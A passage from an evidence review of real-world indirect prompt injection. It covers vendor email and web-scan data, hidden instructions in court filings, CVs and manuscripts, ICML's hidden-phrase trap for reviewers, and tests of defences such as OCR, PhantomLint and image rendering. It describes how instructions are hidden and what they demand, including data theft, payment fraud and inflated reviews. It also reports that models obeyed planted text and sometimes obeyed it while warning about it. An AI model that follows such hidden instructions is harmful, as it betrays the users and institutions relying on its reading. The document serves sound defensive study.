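However, a security company learns mainly about the attacks its filter catches. An email that fooled Sublime's filter would have arrived as ordinary mail, and Wescott would have heard of it only if a customer reported it. His remark is good evidence that the method often fails against Sublime's product, but it can't prove that the method always fails.

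Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) describes the same method on a much larger scale. Between April and July, the email security company detected more than a million phishing emails that promised gift cards or reward points and contained hidden stories or project notes. This is again a count of planted text, which in this case was harmless padding. Barracuda warns that such padding can influence a language model's judgement but doesn't report how often it made a filter approve a phishing email.

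Barracuda's total for those months is smaller than Microsoft's for a single day. The two companies searched for different things among different customers, so the totals are weak evidence of which method is more common.

Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, analysed more than a year of email data starting in March 2024 and found hidden content far more often in spam than in legitimate mail. Hidden text is thus a useful sign of spam, but a much weaker sign that an email contains instructions for an assistant, since spammers were already hiding text to get past filters.

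### Instructions in real phishing emails

Few examples of actual instructions in criminals' emails have been published, and they come without totals. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, describe a phishing campaign that Sublime detected. The emails contained a link to a false document, which led to a page that stole passwords. A paragraph in small grey type, placed below a long blank space, imitated the information a browser passes to its built-in assistant about the user's open tabs. It was written as if an AI system were describing its own rules.

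Scholten and Filar interpret the paragraph as an attempt to make an AI scanner overlook the phishing link. That is possible, but the paragraph contains no instruction to approve the email. It begins with a stray remark about old HTML editors, which reads like part of a request for help with formatting. The attacker might have asked a browser's assistant to write the email and then pasted in too much of the conversation. Scholten and Filar don't discuss this explanation. Their filter flagged the emails, so even if the paragraph was an attack, the evidence shows only that someone planted it and that it failed against one scanner.

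On 7 October 2026, Barracuda described a campaign closer to the attacks that researchers have demonstrated on mail assistants. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the phishing email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain. It contained a password-protected attachment and a hidden instruction for the recipient's assistant. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant's summary could still lead the recipient to open it by presenting it as legitimate or urgent.

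Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, so the campaign is evidence only that somebody planted such an instruction in real phishing mail. Barracuda describes the effect on the assistant only as something that could happen. The company gives another example much like the one in the table above, an invoice email with a hidden instruction to add a false urgent task that changes a supplier's payment details. This is worrying because changing payment details is already a common form of fraud, but Infosecurity Magazine gives no figure for how often Barracuda has seen such emails.

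Security companies sometimes mix such findings with researchers' demonstrations. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) says the company's analysts had found malicious prompts hidden in emails, but its example is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft had already fixed, not an email that criminals had sent.

Addison (2026), in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler*, reports that the security company Darktrace found a 90% rise in the number of customer installations with signs of possible prompt injection after it began monitoring for them in late 2025. The figure covers suspected attempts to plant prompts. Without a starting number, readers cannot tell whether the rise was from 10 installations to 19 or from 1,000 to 1,900. An installation with one suspicious email also counts the same as one with hundreds.

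Addison acknowledges that cases can't always be attributed with certainty and that there are only a handful of documented victims so far. She doesn't identify any of them, and the two attacks she describes, including the ShadowLeak attack on ChatGPT, are demonstrations by researchers.

### Google's scan of the web

Researchers can examine the public web without permission, so studies of it are easier to check. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive with monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages each. It first looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, such as an order to ignore instructions. Google then used Gemini to check whether each suspicious passage fitted the page around it, and people reviewed the results.

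The extra steps were necessary because most pages with such phrases were research papers, blog posts and articles about prompt injection, so a simple phrase count would have risen whenever the subject was in the news.

Most of the real instructions were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. One site tried to send agents to a page that never finishes loading. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete files. It judged most of these to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and it saw no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

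Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious cases increased by 32%. This figure measures injections planted in web pages, and Google doesn't give the underlying number of cases. If that number was small, a few new websites could account for the whole increase. Snapshots also vary in size, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for that. An upward trend is plausible, but a three-month comparison is weak evidence for Google's forecast that attacks will soon grow in scale and sophistication.

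Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* calls the increase sharp. It also covers a separate search by Forcepoint, which found a page with complete instructions for an agent to make a PayPal payment. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, which it considers a sign of organised tools.

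### Fifteen thousand instructions

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and a colleague, 2026) gives the totals that Google left out. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases. They found 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 of them as instructions to AI systems, on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. More than half of the matches were false alarms, even though the researchers had chosen the phrases to find such instructions.

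Their full collection contains 15,387 instructions. The other 3,312 come from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. The researchers retrieved only results that matched their phrases, so there is no count of pages without an injection, and they can't use these results to calculate how common injections are.

The 12,075 instructions were on 285 of the 24.8 million hosts. One website can repeat the same instruction on thousands of pages, and one template that asks for a story appeared 1,463 times on two hosts. In the full collection, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions. The number of pages matters for an agent that might read any of them, but the number of hosts is a better guide to how many people are planting instructions.

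The site's own operator had planted about 81% of the instructions found in Common Crawl. Their purposes, in the full collection, were mostly unlike those of an attacker who emails a company. Khodayari and colleagues could assign an instruction to more than one purpose:

| Purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Spoil or disrupt the AI system's output | 8,894 |
| Forbid the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
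| Expose AI bots, for example by making them include a certain word | 3,096 |
| Override the task for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Khodayari and colleagues classify 87% of the instructions as invisible to people. Much of this text was never meant to appear on a page, since more than half of the instructions were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends along with a page. A mail assistant has no reason to receive these headers.

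The researchers counted text within the page as invisible if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that web accessibility guidelines recommend for ordinary text. This definition is broad, since many people can read text slightly below that limit. The 87% is a reasonable estimate of the share of instructions that most visitors wouldn't notice, but it includes some text that is merely hard to read.

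The researchers also looked up older copies of the pages in the Internet Archive. About 66% of the copies from a year earlier already contained an injection. This shows that many instructions stay in place for a long time, but not whether the total is growing, because the search started with pages that still had an instruction in October 2025 and left out those whose owners had removed theirs by then.

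### How often models obeyed them

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models would follow the instructions the team had found. They chose 100 different instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, in four formats. They checked the 5,200 responses by hand and found that the models had followed the planted instruction in 81 of them, or about 1.6%.

The three small models had the highest rate of following the injected instructions, 8% (about 24 of 300 responses), when they received the page as plain text. The other groups of models followed them in 2.4 to 3.4% of plain-text cases. Across all 13 models, the rate was 3.9% for plain text, 1.1% for HTML and 0.2% for the complete server response.

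Stripping the tags may therefore make models more likely to follow planted text. But about 20% of the HTML trials and 26% of those with the complete server response ended in an error, because the pages were too long for some models to process. The low rates for these formats are partly due to these errors, since a model that couldn't read the page couldn't follow the instruction.

This laboratory experiment measures obedience, the third of the five stages. The models had no tools, so they couldn't complete a harmful action. The rates also don't apply to the web as a whole, because the researchers selected each distinct instruction once, whether it appeared on one page or thousands. Multiplying the 12,075 instructions by 1.6% would not give the number of successful attacks, because nobody knows how many of the pages agents have read.

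In six responses, a model identified the planted instruction as malicious but followed it anyway. For example, a model could warn the user about the page and still switch to German as instructed. A company that counts its assistant's warnings as blocked attacks would count some successful attacks as blocked.

### Unit 42 and Zscaler

Unit 42 published percentages from its web telemetry without giving the total they were calculated from. Instructions to produce irrelevant output made up 28.6%, and instructions to destroy data made up 14.2%. The figure for attempts to get past AI content checks is 9.5% in Unit 42's text but 5.5% in its chart.

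All of these figures refer to planted text. Unit 42 rates an instruction's severity by the requested action, so a line telling an AI system to delete its database counts as critical even if no agent with database access visits the page. The ratings help identify which instructions would be worst if they worked, but a high share of critical cases does not mean that critical damage is common.

About 38% of the instructions Unit 42 found were in plain view, a much larger share than in Khodayari and colleagues' study. The two teams collected their pages differently, and Khodayari and colleagues included thousands of HTTP headers. The share of hidden instructions depends heavily on these choices, so neither study's percentage can be applied to email.

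Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns with clearer criminal aims. One group posed as a provider of software documentation and tried to make agents pay for access, while the other imitated DeBank, a cryptocurrency investment tracker. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the attackers first raised their sites' search rankings, which makes agents more likely to retrieve the hidden text.

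SC Media reports that Zscaler linked one attacker to ten code repositories for such websites, which is evidence of how much the attacker planted. Zscaler also tested its own agent. That test can show whether the agent follows injected instructions, but not whether anyone's money was stolen.

OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) presents the same research as a report of actual harm. Its summary, which is labelled as AI-generated, states that the attackers caused unauthorised payments and financial losses, but doesn't name a victim or an amount. SC Media describes attempts to trick agents into small payments. Someone who relied on the OECD entry would place Zscaler's finding at the last stage instead of the first.

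### What the scans cannot see

Common Crawl collects only web pages that anyone can open without logging in, and it skips sites whose owners opt out of crawling. It therefore has no access to a company's mailboxes, shared documents, customer records, private code or call transcripts. Most of the case reports concern attacks through these channels.

Scanning more of the web can't close this gap. People who plant text on a public page often own the page and want to keep AI companies from copying it. Someone who sends a payload to a support address usually has no such motive and has chosen a particular company. The mixture of harmless and malicious instructions in email could therefore be very different from the mixture on the web. Most web injections are crude, but that is little evidence of how crude an email targeted at a single company would be.

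Crawlers can miss injections on public sites too. Khodayari and colleagues point out that a site could show the instruction only to AI agents and give everyone else a page without it. Their phrase list also misses unfamiliar wording and most languages other than English, and their software did not read text in images. They therefore describe their total as a lower bound.

Email telemetry covers some private content, mainly messages that pass through a filter, but not leads from web forms or text that employees add to a wiki. None of these studies counts hidden instructions in CRM records, internal documents or transcripts, so a company cannot use them to judge whether its own records contain any.

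### Who has the data

The only large study here from outside the security business, by Khodayari and colleagues, is limited to public data. Security vendors have the best view of what attackers send because they filter millions of private emails that academics can't ask to read. They also sell protection against these attacks. Unit 42 ends its report with a list of Palo Alto Networks products, and Bertiger and Wescott end theirs with an invitation to a product demonstration.

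Vendors' findings can still be true, and those that make the threat look smaller than the vendor might like deserve more trust than an unexplained percentage. Microsoft's researchers could have presented the jump in February as a wave of AI attacks, but they read the messages and reported that it wasn't one. Bertiger and Wescott say that the attacks in the headlines are rare in the mail they see.

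Vendors also have an interest in showing that their products work, so it is unsurprising that Sublime caught both of its published examples and that Microsoft's other protections flagged nearly all of the loan emails. Outsiders can't check how many attacks these companies missed.

A more useful report would give the number of messages examined, the number flagged, the share of a random sample that contained actual instructions to a model, and how many of those reached an inbox. Microsoft and Google each run both a mail service and an assistant that reads the mail, so they could also count how often the assistant received a planted instruction and how often it tried to follow one. Neither published such figures in these studies.

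Even those counts would not measure the resulting harm. If an assistant gives an employee the wrong account number and she makes the payment herself, the loss appears only in her company's books, and someone would have to trace it back to an email that looks normal.

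## Confirmed uses in court filings, job applications and manuscripts

A court filing, CV or manuscript usually has its author's name on it, and the author wants a particular decision from the reader. If the document contains hidden instructions, someone can ask the author to explain them, which is seldom possible with a phishing email because it rarely shows who wrote it.

### A labour case in Brazil

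In 2025, a farm worker in the Brazilian state of Pará sued a farm owner for severance, overtime and hazard pay. His two lawyers put a line of white text on a white background in the opening petition. The line was an instruction for any AI system to contest the petition only superficially and leave the documents unchallenged, according to *Prompt Injection in a Brazilian Courtroom* (2026), an account of the case by the security company Pentesty.

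Galileu, a generative AI system used by the labour court in Parauapebas, flagged the hidden line. Lerer writes in *When Text Became a Weapon* that several Brazilian labour courts use the system. On 12 May 2026, the judge fined the lawyers jointly 10% of the sum claimed, about R$84,000 (US$16,000), and referred them to the bar. The worker still won part of his claim because the farm owner had never responded to it, according to an article from the bar association OAB-MT.

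The lawyers may have been targeting software used by the other side rather than by the court, since the hidden text refers to contesting the petition, which is the defendant's role. Pentesty considers both targets possible. If the target was the farm owner's lawyer, the attack had no effect, because the farm owner filed no defence.

Accounts also differ on when Galileu caught the text. Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* reports that it stopped the passage before the model processed it, which would mean a filter protected the model. Pentesty writes that it flagged the passage during processing, which would mean the model received the instruction and different wording might have changed the outcome.

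Judges at another Brazilian labour court, the Tribunal Regional do Trabalho da 5ª Região, found a line of white text at the end of a worker's appeal with an instruction to grant all his requests. They imposed a fine and ordered disciplinary and criminal inquiries.

A week before the Parauapebas ruling, CIJMG, an advisory centre of the Minas Gerais courts, published *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), which warned judges about hidden prompts. The centre treats hidden prompts as deliberate fraud, possibly a crime, and the more familiar problem of lawyers citing AI-invented cases as negligence. Acre's state court, the Tribunal de Justiça do Estado do Acre, adopted the guidance in July, according to its *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026* (2026).

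The centre also offers judges a standing instruction for their own AI tools to report the text of any hidden prompt they find and draft an order fining the party that inserted it. A judge would need to check the draft carefully, because a party can submit a contract or report without knowing that somebody else hid text in it.

### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, was suing a medical company in Connecticut over privacy and discrimination. In July 2026, he filed a motion with white text at the top and bottom telling any AI model reviewing it to agree with the motion and correct an earlier ruling by the clerk. *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines—literally* (Ward, 2026) and Mondaq date the motion to 24 July, while Gizmodo's *Dude Reportedly Hides Prompt Injections in Legal Filing* gives 26 July, a Sunday. 404 Media's *Person Hides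 Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* gives the type size as three points, and Mondaq gives it as four.

*AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) describes how Judge Walter Spader noticed unusual white space while reading the filings on paper. The judge ordered Elliott to explain himself. Elliott then hid more text in later filings, including a greeting on the morning of the hearing and a link to a video. He told the judge that the instructions were an audit of the court's AI systems and that the later messages were jokes.

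*Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes much of the 6 August ruling. Spader did not believe the explanation. He compared the hidden text to a private message to the judge that the other side cannot see or answer. Connecticut's new AI rules covered false output, such as invented citations, but did not mention this conduct, so he relied on the court's general authority over its own proceedings, citing the Parauapebas ruling in support. Elliott can continue his case but must file on paper, in person.

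The instructions had no effect on the court, because Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings. Spader still punished their use, writing that "the wrong lies in the attempt". He did use AI to prepare the decision. He translated the Brazilian ruling with Google's Gemini and checked his legal authorities with a Westlaw tool.

Spader raised the possibility in his order to Elliott that the other side's lawyers might have used AI to read the motion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case*. Legal software can be vulnerable to such text. PromptArmor demonstrated, according to Mondaq, that a planted document could make Vincent, an AI assistant for lawyers, display a false login screen. Vincent's maker has fixed that flaw.

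404 Media gave Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against him and, when asked about prompt injection, replied that it had noticed the hidden text and ignored it. 404 Media ran the test once and did not try a copy without the hidden text for comparison. A model's account of its own reasoning is also weak evidence of what influenced it.

Elliott told 404 Media that if an AI system had encountered the instruction, the audit would have confirmed that the court used one. But he could not have known from a favourable ruling whether a model had obeyed the text or a judge had agreed with his argument. An audit would need an instruction that produces an unmistakable result and gives the auditor no advantage.

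### Keywords and commands in CVs

Applicants had a reason to hide text in CVs long before language models. If an employer's software searched for "Python", a candidate could add the word in white type and appear in the results. The hidden keyword is a claim about the candidate's skills, often a false one, but it is not strictly a prompt injection because it gives no instruction.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, count both practices as prompt injection. They searched 196,682 real CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, and flagged 2,030, or about 1%.

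| | Recent applicants | Employers' candidate databases |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2024 to November 2025 | July 2019 to December 2025 |
| CVs examined | 83,277 | 113,405 |
| CVs flagged | 993 (1.19%) | 1,037 (0.91%) |
| Flagged CVs with instructions | 9.5% | 4.3% |

The instructions therefore appeared in only about 140 CVs, or one in 1,400. The other flagged CVs contained hidden text that listed skills, qualifications or work experience, or was copied from job advertisements. Most of the instructions combined several familiar tricks, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions followed by praise for the candidate. None used the optimised strings of apparent nonsense that researchers generate to attack a particular model.

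The detector first looked for text that was tiny, nearly the colour of the background or otherwise invisible. A language model then judged whether the hidden text was an attempt at manipulation. Zhang and colleagues checked a sample by hand and estimated that 86% of the flagged CVs were real cases. The false alarms included decorative text and remnants of document templates.

The evidence doesn't quite support the researchers' description of the 1% figure as a conservative lower bound. The figure includes false alarms, so the true rate is higher only if the detector missed more cases than it wrongly flagged. The researchers found no hidden text in 100 CVs that both this detector and a second one had passed. A rate near 1% is a reasonable estimate, but with so few checks, up to 3% of the passed CVs could still have contained hidden text, which would make the true rate several times higher.

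Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that the practice has increased noticeably in the past one or two years. But in their longer series, the rate was 0.6 to 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. They suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of detection caused the fall, but they tested neither explanation. Among recent applicants, the estimated number of such CVs kept growing because more people applied.

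### Whether hidden text helps a candidate

The hireEZ data do not include hiring decisions, so they cannot show whether anyone got an interview this way. Zhang and colleagues suspect that hidden qualifications work more reliably than commands, because much recruitment software first sorts a CV into fields such as skills and education. A command to recommend the candidate fits none of these fields, so the software may drop it. *ResumeShield* (2026), a paper on protecting CV screening, presents this hypothesis as a finding of the study.

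*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) had two models rank invented CVs, some of which contained added praise or instructions. In one test, where all the candidates had ten years' experience, the advantage of using an injection shrank as more candidates used one, and it disappeared once most or all of them did. According to *ResumeShield*, research of this kind shows that injections help when candidates are similar and few of them use one.

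Injections are currently rare. At a rate of 1%, a pool of 100 applicants would contain about one CV with hidden text of any kind, and most pools would contain none with a command. Real applicants also differ in experience, so a clearly weaker candidate could gain a few places in the ranking and still miss the interview. In addition, an employer's software may not pass the hidden text to a model.

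Hidden text can also count against an applicant. The law firm Mintz notes in *AI Prompt Injections* that some recruitment systems strip out formatting, which makes the white text visible to the recruiter. The applicant cannot know in advance which system the employer uses.

These applicants wanted a job, whereas the Notion demonstration used a poisoned CV to steal the employer's data.

### Hidden prompts in manuscripts

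Journals and conferences ask researchers to review a manuscript before accepting it. Some reviewers now give the manuscript to a chatbot, often against the rules, and some authors have tried to exploit this.

On 1 July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *Positive review only* reported hidden prompts in preprints on arXiv, a public server for manuscripts, from 14 institutions in eight countries. The 17 papers were mostly in computer science, and the institutions included Waseda, Peking and Columbia universities, according to the passage quoted in Schneier's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*.

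Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, repeated the search a week later and found 18 manuscripts with hidden prompts. Ten asked only for a positive review, in some cases with no negatives. Three asked the model to recommend acceptance, and two combined these requests. The other three gave it a detailed outline for the review, with impressive strengths to emphasise and minor, easily fixed weaknesses. Many of the prompts were identical, which suggests that authors had copied them from one another.

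*Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, an article in the Dutch university news magazine Cursor, reports that one researcher withdrew his paper after deciding that hiding prompts was inappropriate, while another defended it as a measure against "lazy reviewers". According to this defence, the prompt was meant to catch reviewers who used AI despite the ban.

Lin rejects the defence that the prompts were traps, because every prompt favoured the author. A trap could ask the model to review a different paper, which would expose the reviewer without improving the author's chances. A request for praise is also a poor trap because human reviewers write positive reviews too, and Elliott's audit has the same flaw. Still, Lin allows for different motives, including thoughtless copying, and calls the practice questionable research conduct instead of assuming intent to defraud.

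### Whether the prompts changed reviews

Newspaper reports and Lin's count cannot show that any of these papers received a better review. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) makes the same objection to the early counts.

*Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of the prompts found on arXiv. The model ignored the request to leave out negatives. Its review was positive, but so was its review without the prompt, so the test did not show that the prompt had worked. Lin found that hidden prompts made no difference when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

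More elaborate text can have a large effect. Lin cites an experiment in which injected content raised the average review score from 5.34 to 7.99. It specified which strengths to praise and which weaknesses to play down, much like the outlines in three of the 18 manuscripts. The short commands in most of the others are therefore less likely to succeed. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that authors can also influence AI reviewers without hiding text. In one study, rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised scores by an average of 0.45 points.

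### Hidden text as a trap for reviewers

Conference organisers later used the method themselves. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) assigned some of its 2026 reviewers to a policy that banned language models. All of them had chosen that policy or said they would accept it. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the organisers checked for violations.

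Each submitted paper's PDF contained a hidden instruction for a language model to include two phrases in its review. The phrases were picked at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any particular pair was less than one in ten billion. A reviewer who read the paper would normally never see the instruction. If both phrases appeared in the review, the reviewer had almost certainly given the file to a model and copied its answer.

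The organisers caught 795 reviews from 506 reviewers, about 1% of all reviews. They checked each one by hand, in case the reviewer was only reporting the hidden text, and calculated a probability of 0.0001 that they had wrongly flagged even one review. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reviewing in connection with their own submissions, and the conference rejected the 497 papers involved.

These reviews are the clearest evidence in this section that hidden instructions work outside the laboratory. In 795 cases, a model followed text hidden in a real document, and the reviewer who was supposed to judge it passed on the result. The random phrases rule out the other explanations that are possible for a favourable review or a good CV ranking.

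They still don't provide a success rate, because nobody knows how many reviewers removed the phrases before submitting or used a model that ignored the instruction. In the organisers' tests before the deadline, most models complied more than 80% of the time. A request to include two harmless phrases is also easier to satisfy than one to praise a bad paper, so the result does not show that authors' prompts worked equally well.

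NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, also hid prompts in papers it sent to reviewers in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the prompts included phrases such as "The claims of the paper". An honest reviewer could easily write those words, so they would be much weaker evidence on their own than ICML's random pairs. The organisers declined to discuss the details and may have used additional checks.

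The NeurIPS trap also confused a reviewer who had done nothing wrong. Sören Auer, a computer scientist, converted a paper from PDF to Word, saw the hidden prompt and rejected the paper, believing its authors had inserted it. He reversed the rejection after finding a prompt in a second paper. Auer worries that other reviewers may have made the same mistake, and objects to treating reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, told The Transmitter that researchers there had overwhelmingly supported it.

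### How the cases came to light

Elliott's text left a gap on the page, and he continued after the judge had noticed it. A more careful litigant might never have appeared in the news. Lin searched preprints for phrases known from earlier cases and found prompts that authors had forgotten to remove or saw no need to remove. An author could add a prompt to the reviewers' copy and delete it before posting the paper. Most manuscripts submitted to conferences and journals are confidential, so outsiders cannot search them.

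Known cases are therefore a poor guide to how common the practice is, and they probably make it look cruder than it is. They are also a biased sample of outcomes. A court investigates a filing after someone has noticed the hidden text, usually before it has influenced a decision. If a hidden instruction succeeds, the recruiter sees a strong candidate or the author receives a good review, and no one has a reason to inspect the file. This is not evidence that many undiscovered attacks succeeded, because a prompt that no model read, or that a model ignored, would leave just as little trace.

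The known ICML cases, by contrast, are all successes, because the organisers detected reviewers only when the hidden instruction had worked. Averaging them with the failed court filings would give a meaningless success rate.

Zhang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by scanning a large collection of CVs, whether or not anyone had complained about them. Courts could scan their archives of electronic filings too, and might find instructions that nobody noticed. To learn whether these instructions affected a ruling, a court would also need a record of which AI tools read the filing and what they produced.

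## Tests of defences

A company can defend against a hidden instruction to change a supplier's bank details by keeping the instruction from reaching the model, making the model less likely to follow it, or requiring an employee to approve any change to the details. Researchers have published far more tests of filters and models than of rules that limit what an agent may do.

### Passing on only what a person would see

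The most direct way to keep hidden text from a model is to give it only the text that OCR extracts from an image of the email or document. This works against most hiding methods, but the model also loses folded text that the user may want and any words that the OCR software misreads.

Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, built PDFs with 25 kinds of mismatch between the visible page and the extracted text, and submitted them to seven commercial AI services. Each service was vulnerable to between 12 and 21 of the 25 kinds. The planted text contained false facts, not commands, so the test measured whether the services' answers used the wrong version of a document.

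Of the 25 mismatches, 12 worked on Gemini through Google's programming interface, but none worked in its web chat. The web chat also resisted all 25 in 40-page and 80-page files, but 21 worked in a 120-page file. Liu and Ming infer that the web chat reads shorter files as images and longer ones as extracted text, possibly to save money. Users got no notice of the change, so a company that tested the product only with short files would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

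Software can instead delete hidden text during extraction, but it has to recognise the hiding method. OpenDataLoader, a PDF extractor with built-in safety filters, let through text hidden by eight of the 11 methods that Liu and Ming tried. Extracted text can also differ from visible text when a PDF contains no hidden text. For accessibility, a PDF can declare a replacement for a visible word, and some extractors collect the replacement, which a filter for hidden text would not delete.

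*The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a prototype for web pages that checks how the browser displays each piece of text. It looks mainly at transparency and font size and doesn't calculate colour contrast, so it would probably miss white text on a white page.

Invisible Unicode characters are easier to remove. Microsoft (2026) recommends deleting them before an email reaches a spam filter or an AI assistant. This takes almost no time and has few side effects, though a Welsh flag emoji would become a plain black flag in the model's copy. Microsoft does not report how much this lowers the success rate of attacks.

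### PhantomLint and its successors

Comparing the rendered page with the extracted text can also reveal that someone tried to hide an instruction, which a recruiter or journal editor may want to know. Murray's detector, PhantomLint, does this in four steps:

1. It splits the document into blocks of text. In a PDF, it first switches on hidden layers and enlarges the page to include text beyond the edges.
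2. A small language model compares each block with ten typical phrases, such as a request for a positive review, and picks out passages with a similar meaning.
3. For each suspicious block, the program renders the smallest area of the page that contains it and reads the image with OCR.
4. It reports any words in the suspicious passage that the OCR did not find.

Murray tested PhantomLint on 3,402 documents. The tool detected the hidden prompts in all 26 files he made and in all 113 real documents that contained one, mostly CVs and preprints. Among 3,257 papers accepted by ICML in 2025, it raised three false alarms, a rate of about 0.09%.

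Murray found most of the real documents by searching for phrases much like the ten on the detector's list, so the perfect detection rate may not hold for other hidden prompts. An instruction about a supplier's bank details, for example, resembles none of the ten phrases. PhantomLint found no hidden prompts in the ICML papers, which Murray had chosen because the organisers had reported such prompts in accepted papers. The authors may have removed the prompts before publication, or the detector may have missed some.

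PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per paper on a 2021 laptop. At that speed, a company that receives 2,000 such PDFs a day would need about 38 hours of computing time to check each day's files.

Liu and Ming's scanner looks for features of a file that can make its extracted text differ from its visible text, regardless of what the text means. It averaged under 0.3 seconds per academic paper, compared with more than 20 seconds for rendering and OCR on the same hardware. Each of its rules detected the example it was written for, which is a minimal test. Legitimate files can also have some of these features, such as replacement text for accessibility.

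Thienpreecha and Subramanian trained a detector on the structure and text of PDFs. In a test on 2,919 files, it missed two of the 973 with hidden instructions and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones, or 4%. PromptGuard, a Meta classifier, found 25% of the hidden instructions. It received only the extracted text, which doesn't show which sentences were invisible in the PDF.

If 1% of 10,000 CVs contained hidden text, the rate in the hireEZ data, the detector would flag about 500, of which only about 100 would be real cases. The test files were one-page documents generated by a program, so the detector's accuracy on real documents is also unknown. When the instruction was spread through the text as an acrostic, a method the detector was not trained on, it scored the planted file higher than its harmless twin in only 42% of pairs, which is worse than guessing.

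All these methods depend on a difference between what a person sees and what the model receives. *PhantomLint* also covers six real documents with prompts in plain view, and the detector correctly did not flag any of them, since nothing was hidden. Neither the detector nor the removal of invisible text would stop an instruction in ordinary type halfway down a 42,000-character description field, or one that a guest speaks during a recorded call.

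### Making the model less likely to obey

Developers can put markers around untrusted text and tell the model to treat everything between them as data, which adds a few tokens. David C cites Microsoft research in which such marking made injection harder, but Ye and colleagues' experiments suggest that a payload written in the style of a trusted source can influence the model more than a label does.

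Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, marked untrusted text by converting it into an image. Their software draws all the stored text in black on white, including any text hidden from people. The idea is that models learn to follow instructions mainly from typed text and treat images as something to describe. When six models received one instruction as text and a conflicting one as an image, they were 2 to 300 times as likely to follow the text as the image.

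The researchers tested the defence on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks for agents. They used seven fixed attacks, plus attacks from two automated systems and seven human experts, who spent 144 hours trying to beat the defence. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the untrusted content arrived as text and as an image.

| Model | Fixed attacks, text | Fixed attacks, image | Adaptive attacks, text | Adaptive attacks, image |
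|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 7.7% | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.8% | 12.3% | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% | 49.2% | 100.0% | 97.8% |

Attackers who adapt to a defence succeed much more often than the attacks in fixed test sets. The adaptive rates cover only banking tasks and count a case as a success if any of the collected attacks worked, so the two pairs of columns aren't directly comparable. But a company that had seen only the fixed results for GPT-5.5 would have thought the problem was solved.

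Using images reduces task success slightly in conversation and more in programming. On simulated customer-service tasks, success fell by 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points. On 100 software repairs, it fell by 10 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 9 for Claude Haiku 4.5, because a single misread character can ruin an edit, but it did not fall for Kimi K2.6. Running costs at most doubled. The defence doesn't protect against instructions that arrive in a screenshot or scan, and it may weaken as developers train models to take instructions from images. When Zhang and colleagues trained three models this way on harmless examples, the success rate of attacks through images rose by 13 to 19 points.

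A classifier can scan text before the model receives it and block or clean anything suspicious. Zhang and colleagues compared three such tools with their own method, which uses images, on GPT-5.4 mini. Without a defence, 82.1% of attacks succeeded. PromptLocate, which deletes suspected instructions, made no difference. DataSentinel, which blocks suspicious inputs, reduced the rate to 64.3%, DataFilter, which rewrites them, to 32.1%, and the image method to 3.6%. DataFilter also lowered the share of harmless questions the model answered correctly from 98% to 88%, while the image method raised it to 100%. The researchers were testing their own method, and the attacks were not tailored to any of the four defences, so the ranking could change against a determined attacker.

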